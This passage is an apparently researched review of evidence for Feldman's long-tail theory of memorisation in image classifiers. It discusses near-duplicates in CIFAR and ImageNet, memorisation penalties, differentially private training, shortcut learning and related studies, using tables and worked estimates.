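In a training set of *n* images, a subpopulation with frequency 1/*n* has one image on average. Its expected number of test images is the test set size divided by *n*, and the chance of at least one can be calculated from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events.

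| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training images (*n*) | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected test images from a subpopulation with frequency 1/*n* | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Chance of at least one | 18% | 4% |
| Memorised training images | 18,099 | about 410,000 |
| Expected matches if each came from such a subpopulation | about 3,600 | about 16,000 |
| High-influence pairs found | 1,015 | 1,641 |

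(The ImageNet count of memorised images uses the threshold of 0.3, so it is somewhat too low for this comparison.)

Even if every memorised image came from a subpopulation common enough to matter, 82% of those in CIFAR-100 and 96% of those in ImageNet would have no similar image in the test set. Failing to detect a benefit from most memorised images is therefore weak evidence against the theory.

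But the size of the test set explains only part of the shortfall. Feldman and Zhang found only 28% of the expected number of matches on CIFAR-100 and 10% on ImageNet. Part of the difference could arise because typical singletons are rarer than 1/*n*. In the earlier Zipf example, their average frequency was 0.47/*n*, which would reduce the expected number on CIFAR-100 to about 1,700, still well above the 1,015 found.

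#### Some benefits are too small to detect

A memorised image may resemble a test image but have an influence on it below 0.15. The resemblance could be loose, or there might be little room for improvement. If networks trained without the memorised image already classify the test image correctly 90% of the time, adding the memorised image can raise that figure by at most 10 percentage points.

The benefit could also be spread over many test images. Zhou and colleagues showed in artificial tasks that memorising rare features can help with new combinations of those features. If a test image combines several such features, several training images might each slightly improve its prediction without any of them forming a high-influence pair with it.

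The retraining experiment bounds such effects only for the images it removed, not for the other 17,000. The total benefit of the removed images to the rest of the test set was about 0.16 points.

#### Some memorisation is useless

Feldman's theory predicts that an accurate learner will memorise many useless labels, meaning ones that don't improve its test predictions. In his two-class example, most of the memorised labels were useless, so finding the same for memorised images on CIFAR-100 would not refute the theory. The number of useless memorised images is a poor test of the theory because almost any number would be compatible with it.

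Wrong labels probably account for only a minority of the 17,000 memorised images. If CIFAR-100's training labels are wrong as often as its test labels, about 2,900 are wrong, which is 16% of the number of memorised images. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* flagged more images than that, and they would make up about a third of the memorised images if all of them were memorised. Discarding the flagged images improved accuracy, so on balance they harmed the network in that study. This is also some evidence that learners can partly separate useful examples from useless ones, which Feldman's model assumes they cannot do.

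#### Which explanation is right?

The existing data give one hint that many useful memorised images have no match in the test set. If each useful image had several similar test images on average, many would appear in several high-influence pairs, but Feldman and Zhang report that most appear in only one. This pattern is typical when a sample has missed most of what exists, although near-duplicates could also produce it.

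The pair counts cannot distinguish small benefits from none. One could remove the roughly 17,000 memorised images that appear in no pair, retrain, and compare the drop in test accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random images in the same class proportions. A large drop spread thinly over the test set would point to many small influences. This experiment would still miss the benefit of memorising any image whose subpopulation is absent from the test set.

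Finding those images would require more test data from the same source. With 50,000 new test images instead of 10,000, a training image from a subpopulation with frequency 1/*n* would have a 63% chance of at least one match, while an outlier from a subpopulation with frequency 1/*n*² would still have almost no chance. For ImageNet, the same test would require about 1.3 million new labelled photographs.

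## Are the gains caused by near-duplicates of test images?

Near-duplicates of test images cause some of the gains. On CIFAR-100, they could account for about half of the benefit that Feldman and Zhang measured, and possibly more, but not all of it. On ImageNet, their share is probably smaller.

In 2020, a NeurIPS reviewer of Feldman and Zhang's paper argued that a truly rare training image is very unlikely to have a match in the test set. The matches may exist only because many subpopulations consist of near-duplicates that happened to be divided between the training and test sets. In that case, the long tail theory would matter much less for data without such near-duplicates.

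Matches between training and test images are not suspicious in themselves. An outlier should hardly ever have one, but an atypical image with a frequency of 1/*n* has an 18% chance of a match in CIFAR-100's test set, and there may be thousands of such images. The 1,015 pairs on CIFAR-100 are fewer than the theory would allow. How well the gains support the theory depends on whether the two pictures in a pair show similar things or are practically the same picture. Memorising a photograph helps a model classify a second copy of it whether or not the data has a long tail, and that is of little use to someone who photographs a new bee.

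Feldman and Zhang agree that the strongest influences are artefacts of data collection, so memorisation might be unnaturally important on CIFAR and ImageNet. But they replied to the reviewer that many pairs with influences between about 0.15 and 0.3 do not look like artefacts, so memorisation would still be important without the near-duplicates.

### How many CIFAR test images have a near-duplicate?

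CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million pictures gathered by sending some 75,000 search terms to image search engines. Search engines often return the same picture several times, with different crops or colour balances.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for these copies. They trained a small network on each training set and used its internal features to find the closest training image to every test image. One annotator then went through the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 pairs in a row that were clearly different. A pair counted as a duplicate if it fell into one of three categories:

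- The two images were identical in almost every pixel.
- They came from the same camera shot but differed in processing, such as colour, scale or position.
- They showed different content, but so similar that the difference was visible only at a second glance.

Most duplicates were processed versions of the same shot. By this count, 10% of CIFAR-100's test images and 3.3% of CIFAR-10's have a duplicate in the training set or elsewhere in the test set. For 891 test images in CIFAR-100 (8.9%) and 286 in CIFAR-10 (2.9%), there is a duplicate in the training set. Barz and Denzler suggest that CIFAR-100 has more duplicates because its classes are narrower, and it is harder to find 500 different pictures of maple trees than 5,000 of birds. Cockroaches had the most, with 33 duplicates in a class with 100 test images.

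The count depends on how similar two images had to be for the annotator to call them near-duplicates. Barz and Denzler mention that Recht and colleagues had put the share for CIFAR-10 at 8%, more than twice their own figure.

Networks rarely misclassify these images. A ResNet-110 got 2.9% of the duplicated CIFAR-100 test images wrong, compared with 26.1% of the whole test set. It got none of the duplicated CIFAR-10 test images wrong.

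### What happens on a cleaned test set

Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates in the test sets with other pictures from Tiny Images and called the results ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100. They left the training sets unchanged, then trained six networks and tested each on the old and new test sets.

| Network | CIFAR-10 error | ciFAIR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error | ciFAIR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
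| Plain-11 | 5.91% | 6.43% | 27.82% | 31.34% |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26% | 5.77% | 26.05% | 29.24% |
| WRN-28-10 | 3.89% | 4.25% | 18.95% | 21.48% |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.90% | 4.20% | 18.62% | 21.02% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 3.56% | 3.95% | 18.38% | 20.84% |
| PyramidNet-272 | 3.58% | 4.00% | 17.05% | 19.38% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the six networks changed only on CIFAR-10, where WRN-28-10 and DenseNet-BC, previously 0.01 points apart, swapped places. But Barz and Denzler note that all six networks could memorise the entire training set, so the comparison does not show how a network that memorises less would have performed.

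The drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 somewhat overstates the effect of duplicates. The ResNet-110 figures imply an error of about 28.3% on the 9,109 test images without a duplicate in the training set, so deleting the other 891 would have raised the model's overall error by about 2.3 points, not 3.2. The rest of the increase came from the replacement pictures, which were harder, with an implied error of about 38%. One likely reason is that Barz and Denzler rejected any candidate that looked too much like one of its three nearest neighbours in the existing training and test sets. This rule excludes copies, but it also excludes different photographs that happen to look very much alike, which are the matches the long tail theory predicts.

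### Are the high-influence pairs the same images?

The 1,015 high-influence pairs on CIFAR-100 contain 888 test images, and Barz and Denzler found 891 test images with a duplicate in the training set. If these were the same images, the pairs would provide almost no evidence for the long tail theory.

The 888 test images in the pairs cannot all be among the 891 with known duplicates, because they are too hard to classify. Feldman and Zhang's ResNet-50 networks, trained on the full training set, classified 72.14% of the 888 correctly, which leaves about 247 errors per network. A ResNet-110, which is slightly less accurate overall, made only about 26 errors on all 891 duplicated images. So at least 221 of the 247 errors should come from test images without a known duplicate. An influence of 0.15 requires networks trained with the helpful image to classify the test image correctly at least 15%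 of the time, so each test image contributes at most 0.85 errors per network on average. At least 260 of the 888 images should therefore have no known duplicate, since fewer could not produce 221 errors.

By this calculation, at least 29% of the test images in the pairs have no known duplicate in the training set. If networks classify such images correctly half the time, which seems more realistic, the share is about 50%. The calculation is only approximate because it mixes two architectures and relies on a search that probably missed some duplicates.

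#### Evidence from looking at the pairs

Feldman and Zhang looked at the image pairs and found that near-duplicates and photo series made up most of them only above an influence of 0.4. More than 80% of the pairs had weaker influence, and in these the two images were very similar but mostly came from different sets of photographs. Feldman and Zhang consider this visual similarity the most compelling evidence for the theory.

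Feldman and Zhang's inspection of image pairs is reasonable but informal evidence. They chose which pairs to publish by a fixed rule, at even intervals along a ranking by influence, so they did not pick the most flattering ones. But they do not report how many pairs they judged to be near-duplicates at each level of influence, and they were judging support for their own theory. At 32 by 32 pixels, it can also be hard to tell whether two photographs show the same bee or two similar bees. The NeurIPS meta-review of their paper called it "suggestive, but not definitive" on the long tail hypothesis.

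An influence threshold of 0.4 does not separate copies from other matches. A copy in the training set improves accuracy on a test image only slightly if networks already classify that image correctly most of the time without it, so some pairs below the threshold are probably copies too.

#### How much of the benefit on CIFAR-100?

Removing the helpful training images reduced the number of correct predictions on the 888 test images by about 238, or 2.38 points of overall accuracy. If exactly 80% of the CIFAR-100 pairs have an influence below 0.4, and the effects of separate pairs add up, these 812 pairs account for at least 122 of those predictions, because each contributes at least 0.15. That leaves at most 116, or 49% of the benefit, for the stronger pairs, nearly all of which are near-duplicates or from the same series.

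Near-duplicates' share of the gains would be higher if the weaker pairs included copies, or if CIFAR-100 had a higher proportion of strong pairs. The 80% figure does not separate the benchmarks, and Feldman and Zhang say that near-duplicates are particularly prominent on CIFAR-100. The accuracy calculation sets a looser limit. If only 260 test images have no known duplicate and each loses 15 percentage points, they account for 39 of the 238 lost predictions, which leaves up to 84% for near-duplicates. The true share is probably well below that, because this extreme case requires networks to get those 260 images wrong 85% of the time.

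For MNIST the question hardly matters, because only 33 of its 10,000 test images are in a high-influence pair.

### Suppressing memorisation on ciFAIR-100

Becker and colleagues tested the role of duplicates in another way in July 2026. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with a penalty that suppresses memorisation, then compared accuracy on the original test set and on ciFAIR-100. The penalty reduced accuracy less on ciFAIR-100. (The text says "train accuracy", but it evidently means test accuracy, since the two benchmarks share a training set.)

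Becker and colleagues conclude that duplicates cause at least part of the penalty's damage on CIFAR-100. That seems right, since a network that memorises less loses some of its advantage on duplicates. They show the difference only in a plot and do not say how much of the damage duplicates cause.

The loss of accuracy that remains on ciFAIR-100 fits the long tail theory but is weak evidence for it. The penalty makes it harder for the network to retain features specific to single images, which could reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to rare subpopulations. Becker and colleagues' measure of memorisation is also almost uncorrelated with Feldman and Zhang's scores, so the penalty may not mainly affect the images Feldman and Zhang would count as memorised.

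### ImageNet

ImageNet's makers collected the evaluation images up to three years after the training images, using a similar process, rather than splitting a single pool at random (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*). The same picture could still appear in both sets.

#### Exact copies with different labels

Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, found that 879 ImageNet validation images had near-duplicates in the training set. They removed these images from the validation set and, without retraining, recalculated the accuracy of a network trained on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 81.3%, but it should have fallen if the duplicates had been inflating it. The two figures imply that the network classified only about a quarter of the removed images correctly.

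Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found in *When does dough become a bagel?* that 797 ImageNet validation images also appear, pixel for pixel, in the training set, always with a different label from the one in the validation set. ImageNet's makers evidently removed duplicates within each class but not across classes. Many of these images show two similar dog breeds or several objects at once, so both labels can be reasonable. For the images where Vasudevan and colleagues had a list of all acceptable labels, 66% of the training labels were on it.

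Memorising such a label makes a network more likely to give the "wrong" answer on the validation copy. When Vasudevan and colleagues removed the copies from the training set and retrained a ResNet-50, its accuracy on the 797 images rose from 26.9% to 40.2%, while its overall accuracy stayed at 76.0%. These copies cannot explain Feldman and Zhang's results on ImageNet, because the two images in a high-influence pair must have the same label, and each of these copies is labelled differently from its validation image.

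#### Near-duplicates with the same label

Near-duplicates with matching labels could explain some of the pairs. Kisel and colleagues searched for near-duplicates automatically and then checked the candidates by hand. They counted edited versions of the same picture and photographs of the same object from slightly different angles as near-duplicates. Besides the exact copies, they found 269 validation images that match 400 training images, mostly with the same label.

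Removing the 269 duplicated images from the validation set raised the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet, only from 85.56% to 85.59%. This implies that the network classified about 80% of them correctly, slightly below its overall accuracy. But on CIFAR-100, duplicated test images were far easier than the rest.

Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet pairs contain 1,462 validation images. Even if all 269 images with near-duplicates were among them, they would make up only 18%. If each also gained twice as much from memorisation as each of the others, they would account for 31% of the benefit.

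The main weakness of this estimate is that photographs from the same series are hard to find automatically. Vasudevan and colleagues often saw training images from the same photo shoot or scene as a validation image, but they did not count them. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation images show one building in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training set. Photographs of this building could form a subpopulation by Feldman's definition. Recognising the building raises the benchmark score but would help little on a sample of the world's planetariums.

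Larger training sets overlap more with test sets. Kolesnikov and colleagues found near-duplicates of 6,470 ImageNet validation images in JFT-300M, a Google dataset of 300 million images, though removing them from the validation set changed accuracy only from 87.8% to 87.9%. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reviews similar checks on models trained on web images, where reported overlap with standard test sets ranges from under 1% to 21.5%. It notes that the models' developers did most of these checks themselves, often concluding that the effect was minimal, and calls for independent checks.

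### The missing experiment

A direct test would estimate influence again on test images without near-duplicates. Anyone who still has the 4,000 CIFAR-100 networks could run them on the replacement images in ciFAIR-100 and look for new high-influence pairs, with no further training. If near-duplicates explain all the gains, there should be almost no such pairs. But ciFAIR-100 is biased against Feldman's theory because Barz and Denzler rejected lookalikes when choosing replacements. A fairer test set would exclude copies and photographs from the same series, but keep separate photographs of similar things.

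A check requiring less computation would start by comparing Feldman and Zhang's published influence estimates with Barz and Denzler's published list of duplicates, to see how many of the 888 test images have a known duplicate. One could then remove only the training images that help the test images without a known duplicate, retrain 100 networks as Feldman and Zhang did, and see how much of the 2.54-point loss remains. At four hours per run, the retraining would take about 17 days on one of the processors they used in 2020.

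## What happens when memorisation is suppressed or the data change?

When researchers restrict how much a network can memorise, test accuracy usually falls, but on ImageNet one such restriction raised it slightly. These experiments complement those in which Feldman and Zhang removed training images, after which the retrained network memorises other images instead. Restricting the network while keeping every image is closer to the situation in Feldman's theorem, where a learner does not fit the singletons in its training data.

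A restriction strong enough to prevent memorisation can also interfere with learning ordinary patterns. Lower accuracy is therefore good evidence for Feldman's account only if the drop is mainly on rare kinds of image.

### A penalty on image-specific features

Becker and colleagues based their restriction on the random-label measure described earlier, in which each image is given a random label that stays the same throughout training, and a second output layer learns to predict it from the network's final features. There were 10,000 possible labels for CIFAR-100 and 100,000 for ImageNet. The layer can predict an image's label only if the features still distinguish that image from most others. On ImageNet, it correctly predicted about 70% of the random labels by the end of ordinary training.

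To suppress memorisation, they added a penalty to the network's training loss:

$$-\lambda\log(1-p),$$

where *p* is the probability that the second output layer gives to the image's random label, and λ sets the strength. With λ at 1, the penalty is 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.99. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would reward correct predictions.) Training pushes the second layer towards predicting the random labels, and pushes the rest of the network towards features that make this impossible.

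| | Vision transformer on ImageNet | Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | Fell from about 93% | Unchanged |
| Test accuracy | Rose from about 67% to 68.5% | Fell, even with a weak penalty |
| Average memorisation score implied by Feldman's lemma | Fell | Rose |

Two checks support these results. In the first, Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels on every pass through the data so that no layer could learn them, and the penalty no longer improved ImageNet accuracy. In the second, the penalty also lowered a vision transformer's test accuracy on CIFAR-100, so the difference between the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 results seems to come from the dataset rather than the type of network. ImageNet accuracy reached 69.2% with ten additional output layers, each predicting a different set of random labels.

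The last row of the table complicates the CIFAR-100 result. Training accuracy stayed the same while test accuracy fell, so the generalisation gap widened, and the average memorisation score rose with it. The network still fitted the half-hidden bee, but its final features no longer held much information about that bee beyond its class. In Feldman's terms, the penalty may have weakened the coupling between a training image and others of its kind, which could explain the drop in test accuracy. Near-duplicates explain part of it, as the smaller drop on ciFAIR-100 indicates. The experiment did not test what happens when a network leaves singletons unfitted.

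On ImageNet the penalty reduced label memorisation, and accuracy rose. This does not contradict Feldman's theorem, which compares a learner with the best possible one. A transformer with 67% accuracy is far from the best possible, so it can gain more from better general features than it loses by memorising fewer singletons. It also probably stopped fitting some mislabelled images.

It is also doubtful that the gain came from memorising less. Becker and colleagues attached random-label layers after each of the transformer's 12 blocks, but applied the penalty only at the last. Random-label accuracy fell in the last three blocks and rose in blocks 2 to 6, so memorisation had partly moved to earlier layers. When they penalised all 12 blocks, random-label accuracy fell throughout the network, but the improvement in test accuracy disappeared. They suggest penalising every block was too harsh, because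 early layers may need image-specific features for other purposes.

Other evidence suggests that the penalty only partly suppressed memorisation. A new output layer, trained on the final features of a penalised network, recovered only 14.65% of the random labels, so those features had changed. But an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training set was still right 62.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% without the penalty and 50% by chance.

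### When data are sparse for their variety

Becker and colleagues propose that the effect of memorisation depends on how well the training set covers the variety within each class. A network that cannot use image-specific features has to rely on features shared by the images of a class. These shared features are mostly real properties of the class when there are many images, but some are accidents of the sample when there are few. If most of the bees in the training images sit on yellow flowers, for instance, a network may rely on yellow. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and ImageNet about 1,300.

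They tested this idea in three ways:

- They trained on random fractions of ImageNet. Networks memorised more on smaller fractions, but the penalty improved test accuracy only when most of the dataset was available. If memorisation were always harmful, the penalty should have helped most on the small fractions.
- They added wrong labels to ImageNet. With 10% of the labels wrong, the penalty reduced training accuracy on those images, left it high on the others, and improved test accuracy substantially. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing, three standard forms of regularisation, brought similar improvements.
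- They used a version of ImageNet with deliberately uneven class sizes. The network's failure on classes with fewer than 80 images, mentioned earlier, came with a penalty ten times as strong as the best one for the full dataset, which may have made it worse.

The first and third results fit the hypothesis, though Becker and colleagues show them mostly in plots. Almost any account would predict the second result, since fitting wrong labels on well-represented images has no benefit.

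Their hypothesis resembles Feldman's theory but differs on which test images would be affected. In Feldman's model, failing to memorise a singleton lowers accuracy only on its own subpopulation, whereas they propose that suppression makes the network rely on misleading features, which could cause errors on any image in the class. One could compare the two by checking whether the penalty reduces CIFAR-100 accuracy mainly on the 888 test images in Feldman and Zhang's high-influence pairs.

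The two accounts agree that memorisation should matter less once the data cover everything. The earlier Zipf example, with a fixed 50,000 subpopulations, illustrates how quickly this happens:

| Training examples | Share of test cases whose subpopulation has exactly one training example |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8.7% |
| 50,000 | 8.0% |
| 500,000 | 3.7% |
| 5,000,000 | about 0.001% |

At five million examples, even the rarest subpopulation has about nine on average. But if a larger collection also includes new kinds of image, some subpopulations can still be rare. A smaller benefit from memorisation on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100 is therefore compatible with Feldman's theory, which does not predict the size of either benefit.

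### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits memorisation by construction. A training procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets *S* and *S*′ that differ in one example and any set of outcomes *E*,

$$\Pr[A(S)\in E]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(S')\in E]+\delta.$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is usually tiny, such as 1 in 100,000. If *E* is the set of classifiers that label training image *i* correctly, the memorisation score is the difference between the two probabilities, so the privacy guarantee limits it. Ignoring δ, the score is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.46 for ε = 1, 0.91 for ε = 3 and 0.999 for ε = 8.

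The limit is tighter for a singleton whose label the other images do not predict. If networks trained without it classify it correctly 1% of the time, including it can raise this to at most 2.7% at ε = 1 and 20% at ε = 3. The limit matters little for common kinds of image, because each additional example multiplies the permitted ratio by e^ε. Five similar images at ε = 1 could raise the same 1% to about 83%. Strong privacy should therefore reduce accuracy most on rare subpopulations, if Feldman is right that accuracy on them depends on memorisation.

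DP-SGD, the standard privacy-preserving training method, limits how much any single example can change the weights in each training step, then adds random noise. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) list the low accuracy of privacy-preserving methods among the observations that led to Feldman's claim that accuracy requires memorisation.

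Differentially private training is still less accurate than ordinary training. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) gives 56.4% as the best result for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 without pretraining, while the same type of network exceeds 95% without privacy. For ImageNet at ε = 8, *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) cites a best result of 39.2%, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

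The loss of memorisation probably explains only a small part of these gaps. Removing the helpful memorised images from CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy by 2.54 points, and guessing on every singleton in the ten-class Zipf example lowered it by about 7. The gap on CIFAR-10 is more than 38 points. On ImageNet, the guarantee at ε = 8 permits almost complete memorisation, so the guarantee itself cannot explain why accuracy halves. The noise and the limits on each training step must also hinder learning about common images.

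Better techniques have also closed part of the gap. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, describe how De and colleagues raised private accuracy on a CIFAR-10 validation set from 50.8% to 79.7% with changes such as larger batches, a different normalisation method and several altered copies of each image. Because the gap depends this much on engineering, it is a poor measure of how much memorisation a task requires.

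*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* also presents a method that protects the images but not their labels, and it reaches 82.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. The method differs from DP-SGD in other ways too, so the improvement may not be due to label memorisation.

#### Which test images lose most?

A more specific prediction is that private training harms rare kinds of image most. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, tested this with small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Networks trained without privacy had nearly the same accuracy on test images they classed as typical and as long-tailed, but networks trained with privacy were markedly less accurate on the long-tailed ones.

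This fits Feldman's theory, but the researchers used a proxy to identify the long tail. They ranked each test image by how much it added to the variation among test images of its class, using the covariance matrix of those images. A photograph with unusually strong contrast could rank high even if its subject were common. They did not measure whether leaving out any training image affected these predictions.

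They also analysed a simplified two-layer network. One part of each input carries a signal shared by the whole class, and another carries noise whose pattern differs between classes. When the signal is weak, a network can still do well by memorising the noise patterns. Their upper limit on the error of private training grows faster for examples that depend on the noise than for examples in general. This suggests a mechanism, but it doesn't prove that the error itself is higher, because the result is only an upper limit. Their simulations give more direct evidence, because private training reduced the network's response to the noise patterns far more than its response to the signal.

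#### Networks pretrained on other data

Privacy limits reduce performance much less when a network first trains on public data without them. In the table, EyePACS is a collection of retinal photographs for detecting eye disease. Mokhtari and colleagues score it by AUC, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Task and pretraining | With privacy, ε = 8 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small transformer pretrained on ImageNet | 92.5% accuracy | 97.2% accuracy |
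| EyePACS, Wide ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, all layers retrained | 80.8 AUC | 83.6 AUC |
| EyePACS, CLIP network pretrained on about two billion captioned web images, small classifier trained on fixed features | 72.3 AUC | 73.4 AUC |

The first row comes from *DP-MicroAdam* and the other two from Mokhtari and colleagues. They also report 94.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 for a Wide ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, 38 points more than the best result without pretraining.

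Feldman's argument may explain part of this improvement. In his account, memorisation is needed only where the other data do not predict a label, and pretraining can make the labels of rare images easier to predict. But a pretrained model also has less to learn from noisy training steps, which would help even if no image were rare.

Privacy lowered the web-scale network's AUC by only about one point, but this is weak evidence about whether the network needs to memorise. Its features were fixed, and a small classifier on fixed features may have little capacity to memorise even without privacy. The privacy limit also did not cover the two billion pretraining images, which could have included rare kinds that the network memorised. Without pretraining or privacy, EyePACS scores were below 70, so the pretraining data clearly mattered.

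### When a shortcut fits most of the data

Feldman's theory assumes that training and test images come from the same source. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows how memorising can do harm when this assumption fails. Suppose that 90% of the cows in a training set stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand, while in the test set each animal appears equally often on both. Backgrounds are easier to learn than animals, so the network first learns to classify by background and gets exceptions, such as cows on sand, wrong.

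If the network can't memorise the exceptions, the remaining errors push its weights towards relying on the animal, the only feature that fits every image. A network that can memorise instead fits each exception using incidental details of the photograph. Its training error then reaches zero, leaving almost nothing to push it towards the animal.

Bayat and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for a linear model. Its inputs contain a reliable feature (the animal), a stronger but misleading one (the background) and random features specific to each example. As the training set grows, the model fits all the training data whether or not the random features are present. It also labels nearly all new examples correctly without the random features, but with enough of them it labels new examples by background alone and does no better than chance on the test set.

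In a separate curve-fitting example, memorisation was harmless when the example-specific features were weak, because the model learned the true curve and used those features only to fit noise in the labels. When the features were ten times stronger, the model learned the curve only partly. The result was worst without the features, because the model bent its curve to pass through every noisy point. The example had no rare subpopulations, so it could not have shown the benefit that Feldman describes.

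To counteract the problem, Bayat and colleagues first train networks on separate halves of the data and record each network's predictions on the half it has not seen. They then train the main model, giving more weight to the examples these networks got wrong. They tested this on two text collections and two image collections: Waterbirds, which shows birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds, and CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits. The worst-group figures are each model's accuracy on the group it handled worst, such as waterbirds on land.

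| Dataset | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, new method | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 90.4% | 72.6% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 92.4% | 47.2% | 90.5% |
| MultiNLI (text) | 82.4% | 79.4% | 67.9% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments (text) | 83.1% | 84.3% | 69.5% | 74.0% |

(These figures are for models selected with the help of group labels on the validation data.)

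Bayat and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy on all four datasets and lowered average accuracy on three. On Waterbirds it also reduced memorisation scores, especially for birds on mismatched backgrounds. They estimated these scores with TRAK, an approximation that avoids retraining the model with each image removed in turn. The higher worst-group accuracy could come from either the reduced memorisation or the extra weight the method gives to exceptions.

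This is all consistent with Feldman's argument about singletons. If 10% of the cows stand on sand, the training set contains many such images, and a network that recognises cows could classify them without memorising any.

#### Infrared images of tissue

Something similar may happen with scientific images. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect tumours in prostate tissue using either colour images of stained tissue or ten-channel infrared images of the same samples. The infrared images contain more chemical information, but networks trained on them reached 76.4% test accuracy, compared with 83.9% for those trained on the stained images. Averaging each infrared image into a single spectrum lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the infrared networks had learned almost nothing useful about shape.

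Oh and colleagues then removed the hardest 5% of training images, which they considered most likely to need memorising. They ranked difficulty by a combination of signs, such as how late in training a network learned an image and how often it forgot it. After the removal, test accuracy rose by 2.36 points on infrared images and stayed relatively stable on stained tissue. They then compared accuracy on the removed images before and after removal, which measures the effect of leaving out the whole group but not the effect of leaving out any single image.

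By that measure, the infrared networks memorised less than the others. Oh and colleagues conclude that these networks' main problem was misleading patterns spread across many images, which the hard images reinforced. The size of the accuracy gain is uncertain because accuracy varied by several points between the 15 splits of patients into training and test sets. Removing hard images lowered accuracy on ImageNet, but this result shows that it does not always do so.

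### Text, unlabelled images and training in stages

Researchers have looked for benefits of memorisation in several other settings. The four studies below did not measure how leaving out one training example changes predictions on individual test examples, so they do not repeat Feldman and Zhang's search for high-influence pairs.

**Text classification.** Zheng and Jiang scored sentences for memorisation with influence functions, a proxy for retraining. On film reviews, removing the most memorised 30% of training sentences left the model with about 26 fewer correct answers on the 1,821 test sentences, compared with 13 fewer after random removal. In another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, some of the most memorised examples depended on rare pairs of words. "Keyboard" and "piano" appeared together in only two of the 10,000 training examples, and "iPod" and "mp3 player"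 in only one, so these examples come close to Feldman's singletons. Becker and colleagues applied their penalty to another text network, on questions from Yahoo! Answers, and found no improvement in test accuracy.

**Images without labels.** Many networks now learn features from unlabelled images, for example by reconstructing hidden parts of a picture. Feldman's score does not apply to them because there is no label to predict. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, instead compared the features a network gives to altered versions of the same image. An image has a high score if these features are much more alike in networks that trained on it than in networks that did not. In their main set-up on CIFAR-10, two groups of networks shared 40,000 training images, and each group had another 5,000 that were all left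 out of the other group's training.

Wang and colleagues then removed the images with the highest memorisation scores and retrained. Removing 20,000 of 100,000 ImageNet images this way lowered accuracy on ImageNet classes from 69.9% to 66.5%, compared with 67.6% after random removal. That 1.1-point difference is about as large as the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, removing high-scoring images also lowered accuracy more than random removal did, including when they used the features to classify other datasets. But memorisation kept increasing long after accuracy had levelled off, and therefore much of it brought no measurable benefit.

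Their two attempts to suppress memorisation are harder to interpret. One was a penalty that pushed apart the features of altered versions of an image, which works directly against what such training tries to achieve. The other was differential privacy:

| Privacy | Average memorisation score | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 69.4% |
| ε = 20 | 0.182 | 54.2% |
| ε = 8 | 0.107 | 33.7% |

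Both columns fall together, but at these values of ε the guarantee barely restricts memorisation. The noise added in training could have lowered both.

**Combinations of rare features.** Zhou and colleagues trained networks on sums built from ten handwritten characters, then tested them on new combinations of the same ten pictures. The three designs that processed each picture separately had a test loss between 0.14 and 0.18, which rose to between 0.64 and 2.87 with a strong penalty on large weights. This shows that networks can recombine memorised pictures, but it doesn't show that memorising one picture of a character helps with another picture of it. The only measure of memorisation in this experiment was how well a network fitted its training data.

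Kozal and colleagues studied networks that learn new classes one group at a time and keep only a small store of earlier images. They estimated memorisation scores on CIFAR-100 with Feldman and Zhang's method, training 250 networks on random halves of the data. Images from the same ten classes had lower scores when the networks learned only those ten than when they learned all 100. Kozal and colleagues suggest that a network with fewer classes can fit its features more closely to each one, so it has fewer exceptions to memorise.

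Once training moved on to new classes, networks forgot images with high memorisation scores faster than ordinary ones. To choose which images to store, Kozal and colleagues used a proxy for the score that took less compute to calculate, the point in training after which a network always classified an image correctly. Storing hard-to-learn images helped only when the store was large; otherwise, ordinary images were more useful. *Beyond neural scaling laws* had likewise found that easy examples are better to keep when data are scarce.

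## What does this imply for designing models by benchmark score?

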